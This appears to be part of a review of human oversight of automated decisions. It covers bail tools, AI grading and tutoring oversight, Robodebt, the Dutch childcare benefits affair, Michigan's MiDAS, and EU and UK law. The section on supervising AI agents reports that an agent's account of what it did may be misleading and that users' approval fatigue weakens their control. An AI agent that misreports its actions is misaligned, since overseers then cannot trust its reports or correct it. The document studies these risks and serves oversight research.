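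In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, as one would expect if the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge.

Public scrutiny, however, can make reviewers defer more to a tool without making their decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. This suggests that accountability alone may not improve review. But an election rewards a judge for avoiding one notorious release, and a forum that also examined wrongful detentions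 might have a different effect.

### Interfaces for oversight work

Employers can also change the reviewer's screen. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests, and then to design a better interface. Each person had 20 minutes to check the grades on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

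Many participants tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to choose where to look, such as at borderline grades or the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make. They wanted to know exactly what their role was, how the AI had reached a grade and whether their work contributed anything. They also wanted to talk to other reviewers.

The workshops were short and the system wasn't live. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports on a longer study of eight tutors on a university statistics course, who reviewed an AI assistant's chats with 159 students as part of their normal job. For three months, each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They had plenty of freedom and the workload was mostly bearable, but the task was repetitive, they felt cut off from the students and from each other, and they couldn't tell whether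 their corrections made any difference.

The researchers then changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases with colleagues gave them a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had reason to, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students, and the team used it to update the assistant only once. Changes to the interface couldn't have fixed that. Similarly, a clearer screen won't persuade the city's caseworkers that disputing a payroll match is worth the trouble if the city never tells them what happens afterward.

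Eight tutors on one course are too few to show how common these problems are, and both studies examined people's experience of the work instead of counting the errors they caught. Reviewers with more interesting work seem likely to be more accurate over months, because bored people stop looking, but this has yet to be measured.

### Supervising software agents

All the reviewers described so far judged one output at a time. An AI agent takes many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, and chooses each next step itself. Many agents prompt their user for permission as they go. The user is then both the customer who wants the task done and the overseer who is supposed to stop it going wrong.

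Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. Repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent also produces plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its account of what it did may be misleading. Users fall back on shortcuts. For example, experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

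Suppose the city gives a caseworker an agent that gathers evidence on 20 files a day and takes 30 steps on each. If it asks permission for every step, she gets 600 requests a day. Answering them at ten seconds each takes 100 minutes and leaves her no time to open the files. If one step in 200 is wrong, she has to find three bad requests among 597 good ones. If the agent asked only before two steps per file that are hard to undo, such as sending a letter or stopping a payment, she would get 40 requests and could take two and a half minutes on each in the same time.

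Making fewer requests has a drawback, because errors build on each other. If the agent pulls the warehouse worker's payroll record instead of the cleaner's at the third step, everything after it may look reasonable, including the letter to the cleaner that the caseworker finally sees. To catch the mistake, she would need to see which record the letter relies on and why the agent matched it to the cleaner. So a user who switches off routine requests gives up control if she stops watching, but she may gain some if she uses the time to inspect the evidence at the steps that matter.

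Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and to help users regain an overview of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate people out of oversight work, train them to recognise fatigue and give them practice at the underlying task. They also warn of a loop in which developers train new models on users' responses, so careless approvals teach an agent that bad steps are acceptable.

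This is a position paper, and much of its evidence about lost skills comes from other kinds of automation, from interviews or from people's own reports. Its case for approval fatigue is plausible and consistent with what happened to the Polish clerks under time pressure. Testing the stronger claim, that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them, would require studies that follow the same users over months.

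Approval requests also don't help with an action that nobody notices at the time. Suppose the caseworker's agent can update records without approval, and it wrongly marks the cleaner's claim as closed. If two months pass before anyone traces the mistake to the agent, the cleaner misses two rent payments.

### Choices and outcomes that researchers can't see

In a live system, people often choose whether and how to use the tool, and those who choose it may differ from those who don't. About 30% of the Virginia offenders who appeared eligible for a risk assessment never had one. If officials skipped it mainly in hopeless cases, for example, comparing people with and without an assessment would make the tool look better than it was. Stevenson and Doleac avoided this by comparing everyone who was eligible with people who weren't, before and after the change. They couldn't do the same for the judges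 who paid the most attention to the tool. Racial disparities grew in those judges' courts, but the judges had chosen how much attention to pay, so something else about them might explain part of the growth.

Many outcomes are also unknown. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether it was necessary to detain him. The share of bail judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing lenient and strict judges. Defendants get whichever judge is on shift, so the behavior of people whom only lenient judges release can be used to estimate how similar people detained by strict judges would have behaved. The 90% figure depends on this estimate, and on the assumption that judges follow the law in considering only misconduct.

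Allegheny County's data have the same gap. Investigators don't visit a family if the worker turned down the call, so harm to a child may appear in the data only if somebody phones again. The records can show that workers sent investigators to the right families more often than the faulty scores would have, but not how many children the workers missed. The city could fill a gap like this by reviewing a random sample of its unflagged claims. A county would find random checks harder to justify, because an unannounced visit from child-welfare investigators is much more intrusive than a second look at a file.

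The Polish clerks had less time than the Allegheny workers, but they also had different supervisors, a different task and no caller on the line, so we can't infer that another half hour per interview would have led the clerks to correct more mistakes. A job centre could test this by giving a random half of its clerks fewer interviews a day.

The most favourable result, from Allegheny, may be the hardest to repeat. The workers there had learned to screen calls without a score, and the data end in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the tool was introduced. Workers hired since then have seen a score for nearly every call. If Bainbridge was right that people lose skills they no longer practise, the newer workers may be less able to tell when a score is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether they would do as well as the earlier workers.

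## Official inquiries into benefit systems that failed

The Allegheny workers could correct a wrong score because they had other evidence and were free to act on it. Staff in three benefit systems, in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, often lacked that evidence or freedom, and in many cases no staff looked at the file. The three agencies wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people in total. Official inquiries, auditors and courts later worked out how this happened. An inquiry can make officials hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so its findings cover control points that researchers seldom see, such as a minister's briefing or a lawyer's unfinished advice.

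### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It began with pilots in 2015 and closed in June 2020. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, gives the fullest account, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) includes its overview.

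The law based each payment on what a person earned that fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights. In a simplified example, suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights.

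| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Benefit she received | Earnings after averaging | Benefit due after averaging | Supposed overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | None | A$1,000 | Not claimed | None |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$500 | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$450 |

The software multiplies A$450 by 13 and calculates a debt of A$5,850. A 10% penalty brings it to A$6,435, although the true debt is zero. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, students were especially exposed to this error because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide. Averaging would make someone who worked for six months and then studied for six appear to have earned a steady wage all year.

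Before Robodebt, DHS had matched its records against tax data for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to open a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, got pay details from the employer. They seldom used averaging, and usually only when the person agreed that it reflected their real earnings. Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without any of these checks. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 mismatches in the original plan, so the promised savings depended on skipping their review. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

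The scheme also moved the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some people confirmed that their yearly income total was correct without being warned that the software would spread it across fortnights when they hadn't worked. Others had moved and never got the letter. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

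Many people could have stopped Robodebt. The table draws on the overview and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

| Year | Who could have acted | What they had in front of them | Why the harm continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DHS managers | An analysis in which over 95% of averaged debts differed from manually calculated ones | They were under pressure to find savings |
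| 2015 | Cabinet | A proposal stating that the way of assessing income would not change | Officials had taken out any mention of averaging |
| 2015 | Head of DHS | Possibly nothing in writing about the pilots, in which about 60% of people did not respond | A manager stopped the written briefing |
| 2016 | Compliance officers | Files without the information needed to calculate a debt | One officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her superiors, but the scheme went ahead |
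| 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Two contradictory legal opinions from DSS | DSS explained the contradiction falsely, and he left the question of legality out of his report |
| 2018 | DSS officials | A law firm's draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had it finalised or acted on it |

The legal problem was known from the start. In 2014, DSS lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a month later said no change was needed. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why this had changed.

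The Ombudsman's 2017 report did more harm than no report would have. It concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited it to answer critics for two years. A review that relies on the agency's own account can protect a faulty system from later scrutiny.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS did not appeal. It recalculated the debt of each person who won and kept averaging everyone else's earnings. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, but an appeal would have moved the argument into public view, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives the commission's count of 424 cases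 in which the tribunal rejected averaging. That is about one for every 900 of the 381,000 people who later qualified for a refund because of averaging, not counting those who only had a debt cancelled.

When Madeleine Masterton challenged her welfare debt in court in 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services recalculated it as nil in the hope of ending the case. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on averaging alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

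Compensation took longer. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes a first class action settlement in 2021, which covered interest and legal costs. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. The scheme had lost money even before this second settlement. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

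The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

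### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare. From 2005 the tax authority paid it in advance and often checked claims much later, sometimes after five years. In the years that followed, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The main political account is *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives.

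The Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which benefit applications to check. The model was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications and combined several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it could therefore face extra checks for a reason unrelated to anything they had done. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

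Staff checked the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff were not told why the model had given someone a high score. A caseworker therefore knew that a file had been flagged as suspicious but not what to look for. Unlike the British DWP's reviewers, who don't see the risk rating, Dutch staff had a reason to be suspicious but no way to test or dismiss it.

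Parents could also get into trouble without being selected by the model. After the media exposed a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud in 2013, the tax authority set up a team to pursue childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud. In practice, officials stopped the payments of whole groups of parents who used such an agency, sometimes before investigating any of them individually. The benefits department had also received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recovered that amount every year by reducing incorrect awards. Managers ran the department on this basis until 2019, which gave them a reason to keep finding errors.

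The recovery rule then turned small errors into large debts. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the allowance covers 90% of what is actually paid. A parent receives €9,000 but pays only €900 of her own €1,000 share. A proportionate rule would reduce the allowance to 90% of €9,900, or €8,910, so she would owe €90. Under its "all or nothing" approach, the tax authority cancelled the whole allowance over the missing €100, and she owed €9,000. If officials also decided that she had acted with malice or gross negligence, she couldn't get a repayment plan based on her income. She had to pay €375 a month for two years or risk losing her car or home.

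Parliament could have softened the rules before the first payment. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. Ministers refused, effectively on the grounds that exceptions would interfere with the automatic running of a mass system. The tax authority later had the features of a system-level bureaucracy, and caseworkers who saw an absurd debt had no hardship clause to invoke.

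As early as August 2013, officials told the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents whom an agency had misled with offers of "free childcare". He also received letters from affected parents, but the committee found that he didn't realise how many parents were affected. Two ministries shared responsibility, one for the policy and the other for collecting the money.

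Parents who objected waited a long time for a decision, while the demand for repayment remained in force. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman described the "disproportionately hardline" treatment of 232 families. Menno Snel, who became the minister in charge of the tax authority's benefits work that October, at first thought their treatment was an isolated case. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The committee concluded that the courts had enforced the law more harshly than it required. Judges could therefore have changed the rule for everyone all along, which no caseworker could do.

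The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that officials had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters and that the government had promised each affected family at least €30,000.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether those who had received them had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and reviewed cases dating back to 2007. Fraud is a more serious finding than overpayment because it requires intent, which software can't observe by comparing records.

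In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US appeals court set out the claimants' account of how MiDAS worked. When an employer's figures and a claimant's didn't match, the system could spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter would seem to have hidden income of $500 a week in the other eight. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The state could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value.

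The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations. It then reviewed about 28,000 more cases, in which staff had played some part. By May 2017, it had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

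The figures don't establish that human involvement halved the error rate. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, of whom 930 are innocent. If staff reversed half the findings at random, 93% of the remaining 500 would still be wrong. To bring the share down to 47.5% while keeping all 70 correct findings, staff would have to clear 867 of the 930 innocent people. They may have been that accurate, but they more likely handled a different mix of cases. Either way, nearly half the findings that involved a person were wrong.

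Less is known about who in Michigan could have stopped the system, because the state held no inquiry on the scale of Australia's. Managers had reason to want automation, as old cases made up a third of the agency's workload, according to a contractor's report in September 2014. Appeals should have alerted them to the false accusations, since Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. But the same article says that poor notices prevented accused people from appealing in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) also describes an audit that recommended the agency explain its accusations better. The agency did not say until autumn 2015, two years after the launch, that employees would start double-checking the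 findings.

Courts took years to settle whether the victims could claim damages. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the time limit for suing started when the state took someone's money, not when it sent the notice. In 2022 the court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. In *Cahoo*, the appeals court let claims against individual agency officials proceed, so having software make the decision did not automatically protect the people who had set it up.

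### Could a careful reviewer have prevented the harm?

One way to locate the fault is to imagine the same rule with a competent reviewer for every file, and then, separately, a better rule with no reviewer.

| System | A competent reviewer, same rule | A better rule, no reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Prevents false debts only if free to reject averaging and get pay records | Prevents them, if averaging alone can't create a debt |
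| Dutch childcare allowance | Can correct mistaken accusations, but must still demand full repayment for a small shortfall | Prevents the inflated debts, but not the discriminatory selection of files |
| MiDAS | Prevents many false findings by contacting the person | Prevents most, if silence and mismatched records no longer prove fraud |

Robodebt shows that the effect of human review depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. In 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for DHS, brought back a manual step before staff could calculate a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts. The step added a person to the process but did not require the evidence that officers had once collected. The commission described Robodebt as a systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression".

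Individual review as officers practised it before 2015 would have prevented most false debts, but it was far too slow for the government's plans. A reviewer can also notice that a rule is wrong. Taylor saw the problem because she knew individual files, and she raised her concerns in early 2016, months before the mass mailing began. She had no power over the rule, and the people who did have power over it did not act on her concerns. The commission therefore recommended better channels for staff feedback, a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials, and a body to audit automated decisions. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) still leaves open how one person's successful review would lead to a change in the system.

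The Dutch case is the clearest example of a fault in the rule. A caseworker could have read every document carefully, concluded that the parent was honest, and still sent her a bill for €9,000. In Michigan, the fault in the rule was hard to separate from the lack of a human reviewer, because the rule treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud and the obvious remedy was for someone to phone the claimant.

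Changing the rule would have prevented most of the financial harm in all three systems, while adding reviewers would have done so only where the rule allowed them to reach a different result. Ministers, lawyers and senior managers therefore had the most effective control. Helplines and appeals often acted as accountability sinks because the people who heard the complaints couldn't change the rule that caused them.

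### How far inquiry reports can be trusted

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the reports can't establish how often the same practices end well. Suppose 100 agencies introduce automated debt recovery and staff object in 60 of them. Three schemes end in scandal, all among the 60. The other 57 agencies go ahead despite objections and have no scandal, though some may harm people without anyone noticing and others may be right to go ahead. Inquiries would examine only the three scandals and find ignored warnings in each, so readers may overestimate how often ignored warnings lead to disaster.

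Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. DSS's 2014 legal advice said that an averaged debt "may not" be consistent with the law, and a busy manager could have read that as a risk to manage. This defence is much weaker for the analysis in which over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manual figures, because its meaning was clear at the time.

An inquiry's terms of reference can exclude what readers want to know. The Dutch committee had to finish within six months and focus on ministers and top officials. Its remit excluded lower-ranking staff and the risk profiles that used nationality, so the best-known report on the affair contains little about how caseworkers treated flagged files. Ministries also gave the committee incomplete records. Parliament later ordered a wider investigation of fraud policy, which produced the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens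 en recht* (2024).

Witnesses have reputations and jobs to protect, and the Royal Commission warned that the staff who gave evidence might not represent all employees. Investigators can also reach different conclusions from much the same material. The Royal Commission found that Catherine Halbert, a senior DSS official, had taken part in misleading the Ombudsman, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct on her part. The two bodies applied different tests, so both findings may be right, but each alone gives a different impression of her responsibility.

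Comparisons with systems that didn't fail would help, and Robodebt's history includes one. Before 2015, the same department used the same kind of tax data, but officers had to find evidence before raising a debt, and no scandal on this scale followed. The comparison is imperfect because those officers handled only the 20,000 or so files a year most likely to contain a large overpayment. Robodebt added hundreds of thousands of weaker cases, which would have produced more mistakes under any method.

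## Laws, court rulings and regulators' decisions on human involvement

The manual step restored to Robodebt in 2017 did not require better evidence, but it would have satisfied a law that required only "human involvement". Lawmakers, judges and regulators have therefore had to decide what the person must know and be able to do, and whether that person acts before the decision, while the system runs, or only after someone complains.

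### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

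Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2018, EU data protection regulators said that not every human contribution takes a decision outside the article. If it did, an employer could avoid the article by having someone click to approve each decision. For the review to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

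If the city were in the EU, the law would probably treat its refusals and its holds differently. Caseworkers decide the refusals and release most flagged claims, so the refusals are probably not solely automated, although the cleaner's is doubtful because her caseworker never saw the payroll record. The holds are automatic, with no caseworker deciding them, so if losing a month's rent money is a significant effect, the city would need a law that authorises them and includes safeguards.

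Changes to Article 22 are pending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would rewrite the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present a driver blocked by an automated system can object that an employee could have made the decision, but under the Commission's wording that objection would no longer be enough.

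Member states have been less keen on changing Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that their first compromise text seemed to drop the changes. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), brought back a rewrite of the article in May. Barczentewicz (2026), who argues for lighter rules in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets that this draft kept the "right not to be subject" wording. The draft kept the point about contracts only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can influence how courts read a law but doesn't bind them.

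The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a draft from two parliamentary committees that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

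### When a score is the decision

After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain her score and erase data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the bank had refused the loan.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against this argument in *SCHUFA*. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumer loans when the score is too low. Without this ruling, the scoring agency could have denied making a decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The Court also read Article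 22 as a ban in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

The ruling moves the legal point of control from the bank to the agency that calculates the score. This is often the better place for it, because someone at the agency can correct a false record for every bank that asks, while a bank clerk who spots the error can save only one loan application. But the agency can't grant the loan, so the correction doesn't help the applicant if the bank ignores the new score.

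It remains unclear how strongly someone must draw on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another looks at such applicants' payslips and refuses 60 of every 100. The score is probably a decision when the credit agency sends it to the first bank, but may not be when the agency sends the same score to the second. The agency's legal duties then depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know.

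In the city, every flag stops a payment, so the decision to hold a payment depends entirely on the score. The decision to refuse a claim depends on it much less, since caseworkers refuse only 158 of the 500 flagged claims. It would have been easier to show that decisions depended on the algorithm in the Polish job centres, where clerks changed its result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

### Explanations that people can use

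An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a list of every computing step would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

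Suppose the cleaner's risk score is 72 and the city flags every claim above 60. She would learn almost nothing from a list of 40 weighted factors. If the letter said that her score would have been 31 without the warehouse payroll record, she would know which record to dispute and that winning would release her payment.

A company can't refuse such a request just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. This rule would have given a better chance to the Australian applicant who couldn't learn how software had calculated rental subsidies because someone else owned the software.

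The Court was interpreting a right of access that covers automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If a caseworker was genuinely involved in the decision, the cleaner may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation of the model, even if the model's output misled the caseworker.

### Symbolic review and missing review at Uber

Courts and regulators have examined Uber's treatment of its drivers twice, and the human role differed between the two cases.

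The first case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after accusing them of fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its staff had played much more than a symbolic part. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications, and there was no sign that anyone had talked to the drivers before deciding.

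The reviewers' failure to speak with the driver may have mattered most. A reviewer who sees only the software's fraud signals has little reason to disagree with them, while a driver can explain that a supposed detour avoided a closed road. The judgment also makes record-keeping important, because a company that relies on human review must be able to show what its reviewers did.

In the second case, regulators found no human review. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision of 17 August 2026. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, lists three kinds of block on drivers' accounts: temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority treated the blocks as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They significantly affected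 drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while blocked.

According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, submitted by a human rights group. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet made a final decision.

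Uber rejects the findings. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports a slightly different statement, that Uber no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. The appeal may settle whether Uber ever did so.

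Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine would then be about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers one year and leaves out temporary blocks, and the authority hasn't published how many drivers those affected. The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, so its size is a poor measure of the harm the blocks did.

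The finding on temporary blocks is the most relevant to the city, whose holds work in much the same way. If it is upheld on appeal, organisations will find it harder to argue that an automatic hold is only a preliminary step.

The drivers' complaint seems to have led Uber to change its system, which few individual appeals achieve. But the process took six years from the first complaint in 2020, and the drivers don't receive the fine. According to Sterling, the digital rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

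### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR applies to the organisation that makes the decision, while the EU's AI Act also places duties on the company that builds the system. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and deciding access to some essential public services.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to

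- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

Baum and Laux call a person a gate if no decision can be made without them, and a switch if they can step in. Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires a gate, while a switch can satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. A system that refused all flagged claims after ten days unless a caseworker objected might therefore meet Article 14 and still break Article 22.

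Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, and Article 14 covers two of them, causal power and epistemic access, in some detail. The article doesn't mention the caseworker's deadline or the manager who counts refusals, although a generous reading of "support" in Article 26 might cover the deadline. If the supplier's screen shows only "undeclared income", the design is at fault, and the supplier would have to fix it for every city that buys the software.

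Experiments give mixed support for the duty to stay aware of automation bias. Students in Skitka's experiment followed fewer wrong instructions after training about the errors people make with automation. But recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one, even after a warning. Specific training therefore looks more promising than a general warning.

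The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a camera to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's simulator. Separate checks may work better than sharing a task, but only if the second person doesn't know what the first one decided.

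None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. For standalone systems, such as those used in hiring or benefits, Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' approval two weeks later. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the official reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were running late.

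Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the delay only postpones the problem. People affected by these systems have a different complaint, that they must rely for another year on older laws, which specify much less about what a reviewer's screen should show.

### British law: decide first, review on request

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B keeps tight limits on automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C sets safeguards for other significant automated decisions,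 and Article 22D lets ministers define some of the terms more precisely.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Britain's safeguards for significant decisions made solely by automated means have applied since 5 February 2026. People can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. EU law bans such decisions, with exceptions, while British law mostly permits them, subject to these safeguards.

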